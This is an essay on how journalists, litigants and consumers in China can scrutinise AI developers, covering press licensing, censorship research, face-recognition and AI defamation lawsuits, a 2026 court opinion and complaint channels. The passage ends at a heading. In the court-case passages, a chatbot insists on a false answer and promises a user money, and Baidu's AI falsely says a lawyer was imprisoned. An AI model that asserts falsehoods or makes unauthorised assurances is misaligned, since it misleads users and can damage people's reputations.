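# Outside scrutiny of AI in China and other states without an independent press

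## What outside scrutiny needs, and what China restricts

Outside scrutiny of AI is the examination of AI companies by people who answer to neither the company nor the state authority that promotes it. In countries with a free press, journalists, campaign groups, academics, independent testers and people who sue the companies do most of this work. China is the second centre of AI development after the United States. Its government licenses the press, limits independent organisations and keeps the courts under the leadership of the Communist Party, so either others do this work or nobody does. Russia, Vietnam, Iran and the Gulf states also restrict outsiders, in different ways.

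The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models near the best current capability. In China they include DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund; the internet groups Alibaba and ByteDance; the younger firms Moonshot AI, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax; and Xiaomi, best known for its phones. Most of them publish the trained parameters of at least some of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can run and test these "open-weight" models without asking permission.

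Such a company can examine itself, its government can examine it, and outsiders can try to. Chinese developers publish some safety information, and the Chinese state inspects AI services before they reach the public. The outsiders are the weak part. Their scrutiny amounts to an outside check only if it can change what the developer does, and for that it has to get through four steps:

1. Get information about the model or the company.
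2. Make the information public, or pass it to someone who can use it.
3. Reach someone who can compel change, such as a court, a regulator or a foreign government.
4. Survive retaliation.

Suppose a doctor in Chengdu notices that a popular chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a drug. She can collect the bad answers herself, but only the company knows how many patients received them. She then needs a newspaper or platform to publish her account and an authority to act on it, and she needs to keep her job afterwards. If any one of these steps fails, the chatbot can stay as it was.

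### How Chinese rules bear on each step

Information about a model's behaviour is often easy to get, since anyone can question a public chatbot. Information about the developer's conduct (its training data, internal test results and accidents) usually has to come from an insider or a document, and two laws make it risky to supply. The Counter-Espionage Law, as in force since July 2023, covers the transfer to a foreign organisation or person of documents and data that bear on national security and national interests, even when they are not state secrets, and it does not define those interests. The State Secrets Law, revised with effect from May 2024, adds a duty to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified matters inside state bodies whose disclosure would do harm. An engineer who wants to send an internal safety test to a researcher abroad cannot know in advance how prosecutors would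 treat it, and an official who has reviewed a model has good reason not to discuss what he saw.

The most detailed restrictions apply to publication. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, personal data and public AI services. DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017) gives the CAC's press rules in English. The rules require a licence to supply news to the public online, including through forums, blogs, public accounts, messaging tools and live streams. "News" includes reporting and comment on politics, the economy and other public affairs, so it can cover an article about an AI company's conduct. Only news organisations, the bodies they control and bodies under a news or propaganda department can obtain the licence to gather news. Private capital may not enter newsgathering, foreign-invested ventures may not run a news service,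 and every reporter needs a state-issued press card. Anyone who works without a licence is ordered to stop, which is a heavier penalty than the accompanying fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

China's list of sectors closed to private investors repeats the ban and widens it. According to Huld's *2025 China Market Access Negative List*, private capital may not found or run a news organisation, introduce news released by foreign bodies, or hold forums and award contests on news and public opinion. The 2025 edition also requires prior approval for non-commercial internet information services, while the previous one required only registration. A volunteer group that wanted to post test results for Chinese models on its own website would probably need approval first, and the ban on foreign news would apply to a private Chinese outlet that wanted to relay a foreign laboratory's results.

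Even when a story has been lawfully published, websites may republish it only if its source is on a list approved by the CAC. In August 2025 the list held 1,456 government-run outlets, according to China Media Project's *China Issues Approved News Source List*. Caixin, a respected professional news outlet, was on the first list but lost its place in 2021. The list excludes foreign media and ordinary accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. The authorities also issue propaganda directives about individual stories. Leaked papers in China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* describe how such orders reached the microblog company Weibo and how its staff carried them out, while its parent firm tried to satisfy the censors without losing its users' interest.

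Campaign groups face a different obstacle. Under the regulations on social organisations, the official term for membership groups and associations, most applicants must find a state-approved sponsor before the civil affairs authorities will register them. For a group that wanted to watch AI companies, the obvious sponsors would be the ministries and agencies that promote or regulate the industry. Foreign funding is also restricted. The law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, puts them under police supervision, requires them to register an office or file each temporary activity with a Chinese partner, and forbids Chinese groups to take funds from those that have done neither. A foreign charity therefore cannot pay a group in Shanghai to test a model without doing one or the other. These restrictions hinder all four steps, because scrutiny needs an organisation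 to continue after one person tires or loses a job.

Courts can order a company to pay damages or stop a practice, and Chinese courts do hear claims against technology firms. But the Party's political-legal committees supervise the courts, and the leadership rejects the principle of judicial independence. A customer who sues a shop can hope for an ordinary hearing, but anyone who sues over a project the leadership has endorsed is in effect asking judges to overrule their superiors.

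Retaliation can be severe. Chinese police may hold a suspect for up to six months in a hotel or guesthouse without telling the family where, a practice called residential surveillance at a designated location. China Media Project's *A Prize Against the Odds* cites an estimate that 57,000 people were held this way between 2013 and 2020. New rules in June 2025 tightened approval and added supervision by prosecutors, but legal experts still see significant gaps. An ordinary article can also lead to charges. China Media Project reports that in February 2026 police in Chengdu detained the investigative reporter Liu Hu and a colleague over a WeChat article about local officials, on suspicion of false accusation and illegal business operations, and released them on bail about two weeks later.

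Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a campaign group in Paris, tries to measure press freedom in each country with a single score. RSF (2026) assesses economic, legal, security, political and social conditions for journalism, using a count of abuses and a questionnaire completed by press-freedom specialists. In the edition of 30 April 2026, China ranked 178th of 180, ahead of only North Korea and Eritrea. Chokyi (2026), in *China Remains World's Biggest Jailer of Journalists, RSF Says*, reports that China ranked 179th on the political and legal indicators, with scores of 8.86 and 11.03 out of 100, 177th on the social indicator and 173rd on the economic one. RSF counted 110 journalists and three media workers in detention, according to IANS's *China remains world's largest prison for journalists*. Russia ranked 172nd. According to CBS News' *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years*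 (2026), RSF thinks conditions in China have hardly changed. The index rests partly on expert judgement and covers journalism as a whole, so it cannot predict how a story about a faulty chatbot would be treated, and the press in a low-ranked country may still publish many stories about faulty products.

### The state's own oversight

The Chinese state examines AI services closely, but this is not an outside check. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to go through filing if they offer the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company assesses the security of its service, registers its algorithm and submits the documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can delay a launch or demand changes. The 2017 press rules already required a security assessment for new online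 functions with a capacity for social mobilisation. The Measures do not cover models that a company has built but does not offer to the public in China, such as those used only inside a laboratory. The CAC publishes lists of the services that have passed, with little detail about what it found. It has powers that no journalist has, but it is part of the government that promotes the industry, and it licenses the online news outlets that might otherwise report on how well it oversees AI services.

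### Why the government tolerates some scrutiny

A government that can silence its critics still has reasons to let some of them speak. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, a 2009 paper by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, sets out the basic argument. A ruler governs through officials whom he cannot watch directly, and who have an incentive to exaggerate their performance when they report to him. A partly free press gives him a second account of their work, so he can reward the competent and dismiss the rest. But citizens read the same news and may use it against him. How much freedom he allows the press depends on how badly he needs good administration. A ruler who relies on oil revenue needs it less, and the three economists found that non-democracies with more oil did tend to have less free media.

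Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, built a formal model of a regime that can control how much reporting it allows. In the model, watchdog journalism helps the regime last by improving governance, but it also puts the regime at risk, because unhappy citizens who learn that most others are unhappy too have a reason to join them in protest. Under some conditions, the regime does best to permit investigative reporting on lower officials and to adjust the amount to the level of social tension. It then gets many of the benefits of a free press without the risk of overthrow. Journalists under such a policy have no dependable right to report, since an article allowed in a calm year may be forbidden in a tense one. The model also gives rulers no reason to allow reporting on the people who set national policy.

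In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested two theories about which posts Chinese censors delete. The first is that they delete posts that criticize the state, its leaders or its policies. The second is that they delete posts about events that could bring people together outside government control, whether the posts praise the government or attack it. The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors had reached them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. Across 85 topics, they found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. For each burst, they calculated the percentage of posts censored during it minus the percentage censored on the same topic at other times.

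The difference averaged 27 percentage points for bursts about collective action, −1 for government policy and −4 for other news. Censors also went after pornography and criticism of the censors. They heavily censored posts about villagers in Jiangsu province who had gathered at a battery factory to demand answers about children with lead poisoning, although the villagers were angry at a company. They also removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops but had nothing to do with the state. Posts about a rise in electricity prices and the decision to put China's nuclear programme on hold were among the least censored.

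King and colleagues acknowledge several of the study's limits. The study could not capture what people never wrote, what keyword filters blocked before it appeared, or what threats and arrests prevented. It also describes only 2011. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, objected that a significant portion of the sampled posts coincided with campaigns in which the state was inviting criticism of its own proposals. The survival of criticism the state had invited is weak evidence that uninvited criticism survives. After reanalysing the aggregate data and studying censorship directives, they argued for a more cautious version of the thesis rather than rejecting it.

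In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) used leaked documents from a social media company to find out which users it reported to the government. Content mattered less than earlier accounts had led them to expect, and the writer's identity often mattered more. On their reading, the state leaves room for debate but restrains influential people outside the Party who might become opinion leaders. *Dilemma of Criticism* also presents a rival to the collective-action account, in which the Party tends to ban news that directly undermines the regime's legitimacy. On that view, the Party may ban a report even if it would not lead to protests.

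The censors now also target a wider range of content. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* describes a CAC campaign against content that spreads panic or exaggerates negative feelings, and an essay on mass unemployment from AI could count as either. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises Zirui Yang's argument that removing politically harmless material makes censorship seem normal, so citizens object to it less.

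Theories of this sort also tend to treat the regime as a single actor. Local officials have careers to protect, and they have most to fear from the reports that central leaders would find useful. The police who detained Liu Hu came from the capital of the province whose officials he had accused, though by Lorentzen's logic central leaders should have wanted to read his article.

### What the theories predict for AI

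None of these authors was writing about AI companies, so applying what they say about officials to developers is an inference. Complaints about how a shop, a housing compound or a county government uses AI should fare best. The central government may want to know about these problems, and an agency can settle the complaints one at a time without involving national policy. Local officials will still suppress some of them to protect local interests.

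Complaints about frontier development itself should fare worse. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, made the spread of AI through the economy a national programme called "AI Plus". Someone who says that Alibaba should stop training a model until it is safer comes close to questioning that decision, and Lorentzen's argument that the state tolerates criticism covers only criticism of lower-ranking officials. The evidence from 2011 weakens this prediction a little, because censors then left discussion of the nuclear programme mostly alone. A harsh essay on AI risk by one little-known author might well stay online, but an open letter with a thousand signatures, or a chat group of people harmed by the same chatbot, probably would not. Gueorguiev and Malesky's correction suggests that comments are safer when the government has invited them on a draft regulation than when they are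 unsolicited, and Gallagher and Miller's findings suggest that a famous scientist has more to fear than an obscure one. These restrictions would make it harder to influence a large company from outside, because companies usually listen to critics who are numerous or famous.

These predictions are about speech and punishment, and don't address whether an outsider can see a developer's internal tests or find an authority willing to act on them. A Chinese newspaper investigation into the safety of a frontier model would be strong evidence against the more pessimistic half of the predictions if it was still online a year later and the company had made a change after it appeared.

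## Lawsuits by individuals, from the Hangzhou zoo to generative AI

Anyone with a personal grievance can file a lawsuit, without a publishing licence or a registered organisation. Guo Bing, an associate professor of law in Hangzhou, sued a zoo in what was apparently China's first lawsuit over face recognition. Others have since sued companies that run chatbots and image generators, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on how lower courts should decide such cases.

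### Guo Bing against the safari park

In April 2019 Guo paid 1,360 yuan (about $200) for an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park, according to CGTN's *Chinese court finds for plaintiff in first facial recognition lawsuit* (2020). He and his wife gave the park their fingerprints, which served as their ticket at the gate, and let staff photograph them. On 17 October the park texted him that it had switched to face recognition and would turn away passholders who did not register their faces. In an interview for Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, Guo said he went to look and found staff using their phones to scan visitors.

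Guo had hoped prosecutors would take the matter up on behalf of the public, and sent the text message to a friend in a prosecutor's office. The friend replied that prosecutors would need a firmer legal basis. So Guo sued the park himself that month, for breach of contract and violation of his consumer rights. China had no dedicated statute on personal information at the time, but the park had changed the terms of a pass he had already paid for. He asked the court to declare the face-recognition rule invalid, make the park delete his data and award him compensation.

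The Fuyang District People's Court in Hangzhou ruled on 20 November 2020. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), the judges held that a business may collect personal information if the collection is lawful, justified and necessary and the customer consents. Collecting fingerprints met this test because the park wanted to speed up entry and had told Guo about the fingerprinting before he bought the pass. Collecting face data did not, because he had agreed only to fingerprinting. The court ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph, and pay him 1,038 yuan for his losses and travel costs.

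Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment and ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprints too. Guo had once consented, but the park had since scrapped its fingerprint readers and had no reason to keep his prints.

But neither court struck down the entry rule. Shen (2021) reported in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* that the appeal court did not examine whether the park could go on refusing visitors who withheld their face data. Guo blamed the judges' finding that he and the park had never agreed on face scanning, which meant they did not have to ask whether the scanning was legitimate and necessary. He thought the finding was wrong, since both parties had told the court there was an agreement, and he suspected the judges were worried about the consequences for other businesses. He told a seminar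 a few days later that an order to delete one man's data was "basically a waste of paper". When a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer visited the park that April, an employee first said the face scan was compulsory, then relented when asked for an alternative.

Chinese civil cases normally end after one appeal, so Guo could only ask a higher court to reopen the case, which he said he would do. The April 2021 judgment is still the last widely reported ruling in the case, which has not set the kind of precedent he wanted.

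Guo seems to have suffered little from the lawsuit beyond the time it took. He told Sixth Tone that he had felt little pressure, and state media used the verdict to tell people that they could "bravely say no to facial recognition". This fits the prediction that the government tolerates complaints about a local business. Guo was also unusually well equipped to sue, because he had a doctorate in law and studied the digital economy professionally. He doubted that most people would know how to file such a suit.

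### Did the case change the rules?

In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued the rule Guo had wanted, in a judicial interpretation on face recognition that lower courts must apply in civil cases. Under it, unlawful face scanning in hotels, shops, stations and similar premises infringes "personality rights", the Civil Code's term for interests such as name, likeness, reputation and privacy. A business cannot rely on a customer's consent if it required her face data for a service that does not need it. Residents who refuse a face scan at the gate of their housing compound can demand another way in. The interpretation did not apply to anything a business had done before 1 August 2021, so it came too late for Guo.

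The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect that November. It classes face data as sensitive, requires separate consent for its use, and generally forbids companies from refusing service to people who withhold data the service does not need. In June 2025, measures by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security also prohibited face recognition as the only way to verify a person's identity when another method would serve the same purpose. Anyone who refuses face recognition must have a reasonable alternative. A passholder in Guo's position could now cite a rule that covers every visitor.

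Guo's victory can't have produced the reforms, because they were already being drafted when he won. The legislature had planned a personal information law since 2018 and published the first draft in October 2020, a month before the Fuyang court ruled. That October, CGTN reported, the city of Hangzhou also published draft rules that would stop property managers from demanding face scans. But Guo had filed his suit a year earlier, and the publicity could have influenced officials long before the verdict. He also sent the legislature a proposal that the draft PIPL set a higher threshold for using face recognition.

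Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, also protested against face recognition at the entrance to her residential compound. Police in Guangxi arrested an estate agent on suspicion of scanning homeowners' faces to get into their accounts on a government property app and stealing more than 10 million yuan. On 15 March 2021, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights show exposed companies whose shop cameras collected customers' facial data without consent, and lawsuits followed.

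Guo most plausibly influenced the 2021 interpretation. China's highest court issued it less than four months after the appeal ruling, and it settled the point that the Hangzhou judges had avoided. But the television programme was just as recent, and the interpretation deals with shops and housing compounds at least as directly as with zoos. The PIPL would almost certainly have passed without him. The PIPL gave the CAC the task that the 2025 measures carry out, so his part in them was at most indirect. He probably helped to put businesses' use of face recognition on the agenda of officials who were already writing rules for personal data. That is more than most plaintiffs achieve, but it depended on the government already wanting such rules.

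### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion of 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a 24-item Opinion on AI disputes, its first general document on the subject. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* describes it as guidance for lower courts that apply existing statutes, since China has no dedicated AI law. The Opinion has less force than the 2021 interpretation, because judges can use it in their reasoning but cannot cite it as the legal basis of a judgment. In its announcement of the Opinion (2026), the court thanks central government bodies, AI industry representatives and scholars for help with the drafting, and names no consumer organisation.

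Under item 3, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Mondaq reprints the factors that judges should weigh, including the setting in which people use the system, its autonomy and transparency, the size of the risk, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. A plaintiff can describe the harm, but usually only the company knows what precautions it took.

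A plaintiff does not have to prove fault in two situations. Under the PIPL, a company that has caused harm by misusing personal information must prove that it was not at fault. Someone hurt by a defective robot can rely on product liability, which applies even if the maker was not careless. But item 9 of the Opinion limits product liability to AI products in physical form, so a person harmed by a chatbot's words has to prove fault.

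Item 7 covers false or intrusive content that a generative AI service produces. The provider becomes liable if the injured person notifies it and it does not promptly stop generating the content. The notice must contain preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. Users who maliciously prompt a model to produce such content are liable, and a provider that ignores a notice about them can be liable too. The court borrowed these rules from the Civil Code's rule for websites that host other people's posts. The analogy is generous to AI companies, because their own systems write the defamatory content that a website would only host.

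The court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, was uneasy about companies that ignore obvious infringements. People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026) reports the committee's view that businesses cannot take the profits without the responsibility. The committee left open the use of another Civil Code rule, which makes a provider liable if it knew or should have known of an infringement, even if nobody notified it. The Opinion has no separate item on this, so plaintiffs will have to persuade judges case by case.

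Item 6 favours developers over the people whose data they use. A company may generally train a model on personal information that people have posted themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public, provided that it stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. It needs the person's consent if the use would have a major effect on their rights. The option to refuse is of little use to people who do not know which companies have collected their posts.

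Item 10 covers personalised pricing, where a seller's algorithm offers customers different prices for the same thing. A customer can claim damages if the difference is unreasonable and has harmed her, but she first has to find out that other people paid less. Judges look at whether the seller based the price on her browsing history, preferences or ability to pay, and whether it had a fair reason.

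Items 12 and 17 matter most for outside scrutiny because they can make a company hand over evidence. Liu (2026), in *Supreme People's Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI*, reported how Li Jian, a senior judge at the court, explained the order of proof. An illustrator who believes that an image model copies her work, for example, must show that the model produced the image and that it is substantially similar to hers. If the developer then denies infringement, the court orders it under item 12 to produce the sources of its training data, records of the training process and an account of how the model works. Li said that outsiders have no way to get this evidence themselves.

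Item 17 applies more widely than item 12, which covers only intellectual property. A party who cannot collect evidence can ask the court to do it, and if her opponent holds documents or data and refuses without good reason to submit them, the court may accept her claim about what they contain. Few other procedures in China could force a developer to show an outsider how it trained a model. But judges see the records in a dispute between two parties and need not publish them. The court also left open whether training on copyrighted work without permission is itself an infringement, because opinions differed too widely during the drafting.

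Under Item 13, courts are to give open-source developers appropriate relief from liability. A developer who offers some code modules for free and publicly explains their functions and safety risks may escape liability when someone else uses them to infringe. This gives developers a reason to publish what they know about risks. The item appears among the rules on intellectual property and does not specify whether a large model's trained parameters count as "code modules". Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could still invoke it if somebody builds a harmful product on one of their open-weight models.

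### How a defamation claim would work

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells anyone who asks about a school nurse in Wuhan that she was convicted of stealing medicine. She saves the answers, with the questions and dates, and sends them to the company with a copy of her identity card and a certificate showing she has no criminal record. The company may owe her nothing until it receives this notice, unless she can show that it already knew or should have known about the false claim. If it then removes the claim quickly, she will probably struggle to recover damages for harm already done. The Opinion sets no deadline for removal.

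The falsehood may also return, because a chatbot composes a new answer each time. Blocking one sentence does not prevent another version when somebody words the question differently. If the nurse finds it again a month later, she has good evidence that the company did not take the necessary measures, and she can sue. She has to show that the answers identified her and damaged her reputation, and that the company was at fault. To find out how many people saw them, she can ask the court to obtain the company's logs. If the company refuses without good reason, the court may accept her account of what the logs contain.

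A court could order the company to stop generating the claim, apologise and compensate her. She would need proof of any financial loss, such as a letter from an employer who withdrew a job offer. She could recover damages for emotional distress only if the harm was serious. If waiting for judgment would cause damage that money cannot repair, she could seek an injunction under item 8. The court could order the company to stop providing the service concerned, but only as far as necessary.

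### What courts have awarded

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had a similar experience before the Opinion existed. In September 2024 he searched for himself on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Its "AI Smart Answer" stated that Li had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. According to Legal Daily's report on the "first AI model defamation case" (2026), he sent Baidu a legal letter and complained repeatedly to its hotline and to Beijing's municipal hotline. The company never completely removed the claim.

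He sued Baidu for 1 million yuan and an apology at the top of its home page, according to World Journal's *Baidu AI Hallucination Invents "Nanjing Lawyer Sentenced to 3 Years"*. The Jiangbei New Area People's Court in Nanjing cleared Baidu over its ordinary search suggestions, which came mainly from users' past searches. But Baidu's own system had written the AI answer, so the court found the company at fault and ordered it to apologise in writing.

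Baidu appealed, arguing that nobody can foresee an AI "hallucination", a falsehood that a model states confidently. It also said that some of Li's searches were leading, and he replied that he had clicked on terms Baidu suggested. The judges asked why other Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, had not produced similar results. This comparison is useful to outsiders because anyone can put the same query to several chatbots and bring the answers to court. On 12 March 2026 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment.

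Li got no money. World Journal reports that he had not proved his losses, whereas Legal Daily attributes the refusal to the early stage of the technology and Baidu's attempts to fix the problem. The difference matters to future plaintiffs because they can gather better evidence of their losses but have no control over how mature the technology is. The court also did not explain the standard of fault in any detail, according to a law firm's summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Decision in China* (2026).

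Baidu then failed to apologise, and Li had to ask the court to enforce the order. By 22 September 2026, two years after he found the false answer, he said he had the written apology, according to NetEase's report on the apology (2026). By then, Baidu's AI also appeared to block his name. If so, the company may have used a filter to stop false answers about him without fixing the cause of the error.

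The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result when it dismissed a claim over a chatbot's false answer. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked the chatbot about a university and received details of a campus that does not exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to HK01, the judges reasoned that a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a promise for its company. They also found that the developer had displayed warnings about errors on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, that it had used a technique that looks up documents before the model answers, and that Liang had offered no evidence that the mistake had caused him any loss. Neither side appealed.

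Unlike Li, whose reputation had been attacked, Liang had suffered at most a financial loss. According to a *Workers' Daily* article reposted by CFi (2026), the Hangzhou judges thought that a provider must screen strictly for content the law prohibits, but that existing technology does not allow it to check every ordinary fact. They also declined to hold the developer liable without fault, reasoning that this would burden the industry too heavily. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, takes a similar view. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that he told the national legislature in March 2026 that courts had left AI innovation a "margin for error".

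Companies that sue AI firms have won some money. Mondaq's *When AI "Errs", Whose Fault Is It?* describes two awards by the Hangzhou Internet Court, both upheld on appeal. In one case, the holder of the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a platform where users had uploaded pictures of him and trained small add-on models to reproduce him. The court did not expect the platform to check every upload in advance, but found that it had profited from the service and neglected obvious infringement. It ordered the platform to stop and to pay 30,000 of the 300,000 yuan claimed. In the other, the owner of the social network Xiaohongshu won 200,000 of the 2 million yuan it claimed from the maker of a writing tool that generated fake first-person product reviews for the site.

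An individual can do as well if her loss has a market price. Newsgd mentions China's first case about an AI-cloned voice, in which the Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that recreating an identifiable voice without consent can infringe a person's rights. The court awarded the plaintiff, a voice-over artist, 250,000 yuan. These cases became known because they were the first of their kind, so they do not show what an average plaintiff receives. But even the largest of these sums would be trivial to a company that trains frontier models.

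### What a private lawsuit cannot reach

Small awards could add up if thousands of people sued together, but Guo complained that China does not allow US-style class actions. The law does let a few representatives sue for a group with similar claims, but this is rare outside disputes over shares. A lawyer who tried to gather thousands of plaintiffs against an AI company would also be organising the kind of collective action that most worries the authorities. So a company usually faces one plaintiff at a time and fixes the problem only for that person. The deletion order in Guo's case did not protect anyone else who had given the safari park a face scan, and an apology to Li does not help anyone else whom Baidu's AI falsely describes as a criminal. At least one other lawyer, Huang Guigeng of Beijing, has had to bring his own suit over false claims from Baidu's AI.

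These rules cover almost no police surveillance. The 2021 interpretation exempts face recognition used in public places for public security if it follows state regulations, and the PIPL permits cameras there for the same purpose. People can sue government agencies in administrative cases, but courts do not accept suits over criminal investigation measures that the Criminal Procedure Law authorises. Guo could sue the zoo because it was a business that had sold him a pass. A resident who objected to police cameras on her street would have no contract to rely on, and the judges would answer to the same Party committees as the police.

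Lawsuits over the dangers of a new model face a different obstacle, because a plaintiff must have a direct interest in the case and, to win damages, must have suffered harm. The Civil Code does let people demand an end to conduct that endangers their safety or property, and item 8 of the Opinion covers infringements that are about to happen. But both are meant for an identifiable victim, such as a woman who learns that someone is about to publish a fake sex video of her. A chemist who discovered that a newly released model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent could report it to the developer or the CAC, but she could not sue to have the model withdrawn, because nobody had yet used it against her.

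## Consumer complaints and the prosecutors who act on them

Complaining is cheaper than suing because it doesn't require a lawyer, and it may persuade an official to make a company change its service for everyone. Guo Bing complained before he sued the zoo, but prosecutors lacked a firm legal basis to act at the time. The PIPL has since given them one, and a law adopted in November 2026 sets out how they should proceed.

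### Where a complaint goes

Suppose a mother in Suzhou pays 600 yuan for a year of an AI tutoring app. Its customer-service chatbot promises her a refund if she cancels within a week. She does, but the company refuses to pay. She also discovers that the app has been photographing her nine-year-old son without her consent to judge whether he is paying attention.

A consumer with a complaint may struggle to reach a human at the company. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Wang whose smart door lock failed in June 2026, locking her family and a six-month-old baby out. The after-sales line offered her only a robot. After about 50 minutes, she paid for a locksmith herself.

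If the company won't help, the mother can post a complaint on a private site such as Black Cat, which the internet company Sina runs. The site forwards complaints to companies and shows readers whether they have replied. It can't order a refund, so a company that doesn't mind the bad publicity can ignore her.

A customer who lost 600 yuan because of a chatbot's false promise can use the official route, 12315, a hotline and website run by China's market regulators. She can file a complaint, a report, or both. In a complaint, she asks officials to help settle her own dispute. They mediate, but they cannot force the company to accept a settlement. In a report, she accuses the company of breaking the law, and the regulator can open a case and fine it. If she only complains, she may get her money back while the chatbot goes on making the same promise to others.

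A consumer association can also mediate. These associations criticise companies in public, as campaign groups do, but the state set them up, governments help to fund them and they work under the guidance of the market regulator. The national body, the China Consumers Association, would take the mother's side about the refund. According to CCPIT, the association regards whatever a company's AI system tells customers as part of the company's service. By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a chatbot could not make a promise for its developer, though that case concerned a general-purpose chatbot, not a customer-service agent. According to Internet Info Agency's *CAA Report* (2026), the association similarly does not treat answers from third-party AI systems as commitments by the shops they describe.

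The photographs of her son are mainly a matter for the CAC, which leads enforcement of the PIPL. The police also investigate misuse of personal data. Procuratorate Daily, the prosecutors' newspaper, reported that in September 2025 police penalised a company that supplied training data for AI models for processing face data without first assessing the effect on people's privacy. The cyber police found the company during their own campaign, and the newspaper mentions no complaint from the public.

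The CAC also took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. No court or newspaper could work on that scale. But nobody can tell from the totals how serious the violations were, or whether the CAC treated large developers as strictly as small ones.

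### How many complaints concern AI

The market regulators received 20.37 million complaints in 2025, up 9.3% on the previous year, and 6.09 million reports. The official breakdown, given in Huanqiu's *Ten Features of Consumer Complaints and Reports in 2025*, has no category for chatbots or generative AI. The nearest is "smart devices", with 152,000 complaints and reports, or about 0.6% of the total. These rose by 26.6% in a year, but most were about smartwatches (50,000), smart-home products (29,000) or drones (19,000). Another 17,000 were about smart robots. People also made 697,000 complaints about internet services, which may include some about chatbots.

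CCPIT reports that the consumer associations, which keep separate figures, handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026. That was about 1% fewer than a year earlier, but the China Consumers Association noted a marked increase in complaints about AI customer service and general-purpose AI tools. Customers complained of broken promises, wrong answers and difficulty reaching a person. The association did not publish a total for AI complaints, so the size of the increase is unknown.

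Even a good count of complaints would miss much of what matters about a frontier model. A mediator can settle a dispute over a paid service, but someone who got dangerous medical advice from a free chatbot has no payment to recover and may not think to call a consumer hotline. Outsiders also can't use the regulators' figures to follow a particular developer. The official summary attributes 4.68 million complaints and reports to the 100 most complained-about companies but does not name them.

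A 2026 newspaper article on the National Bureau of Statistics' website reports that 12315 operators answered 92.5% of calls in 2025. In Yuncheng, a city in Shanxi province, officials opened more than 200 local service points, which aim to respond within five minutes and close a case within a day. According to Huanqiu, regulators nationwide recovered 4.35 billion yuan for consumers out of 23.5 billion yuan in dispute. That is less than a fifth, although some of the claims were presumably inflated or wrong.

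Officials also decide which complaints to pursue. The Pingdingshan market regulator's *12315 data report for the first quarter of 2026* shows that officials in this city in Henan province received 1,607 complaints and reports about food, and accepted or opened a case on 986 of them. For cosmetics, they took up 111 out of 231. They may have rejected the rest for good reasons, such as duplication or because the business was outside the city, but the report does not explain why.

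People who complain frequently can get into trouble themselves. In October 2025 eight Shanghai bodies, including the high court, the police and the local CAC office, issued a joint opinion against people who make claims and reports for profit. The Shanghai market regulator's *Reply to Proposal No. 0462* (2026) lists swapping goods, altering product information and inventing facts among the signs of this behaviour. The authorities have also encouraged shopping platforms to improve their algorithms for spotting malicious claims. False claims are a real problem for shops, since a customer can now use an image generator to fake a photograph of damaged goods and demand a refund. But such an algorithm could also flag someone who tested twenty chatbots and reported every false advertisement.

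### The 15 March broadcast

Complaints receive the most publicity on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, when the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), airs an evening programme about companies' misconduct. CCTV answers to the Party's propaganda department and makes the programme with government departments, so state editors and officials choose the targets. Viewers can send in tips but have no say in which ones CCTV uses.

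A company that appears on the programme faces a national audience that includes regulators. For example, the 2021 exposé of shop cameras led to lawsuits and may have hastened the Supreme People's Court's interpretation on face recognition.

The 2021 targets were also safe because shops are private businesses and their customers' anger did not threaten any national policy. The police use far more cameras than shops do, but a show that government departments help to make is unlikely to investigate the police or examine whether the AI Plus programme is spreading unsafe systems. Local broadcasters also conduct their own tests. Internet Info Agency reported that Beijing TV reporters had to ask a short-video platform's AI agent four times, over nearly six minutes, before it connected them to a person. Such tests are useful to frustrated customers, but the agency's report does not name the platform.

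### How prosecutors take up a case

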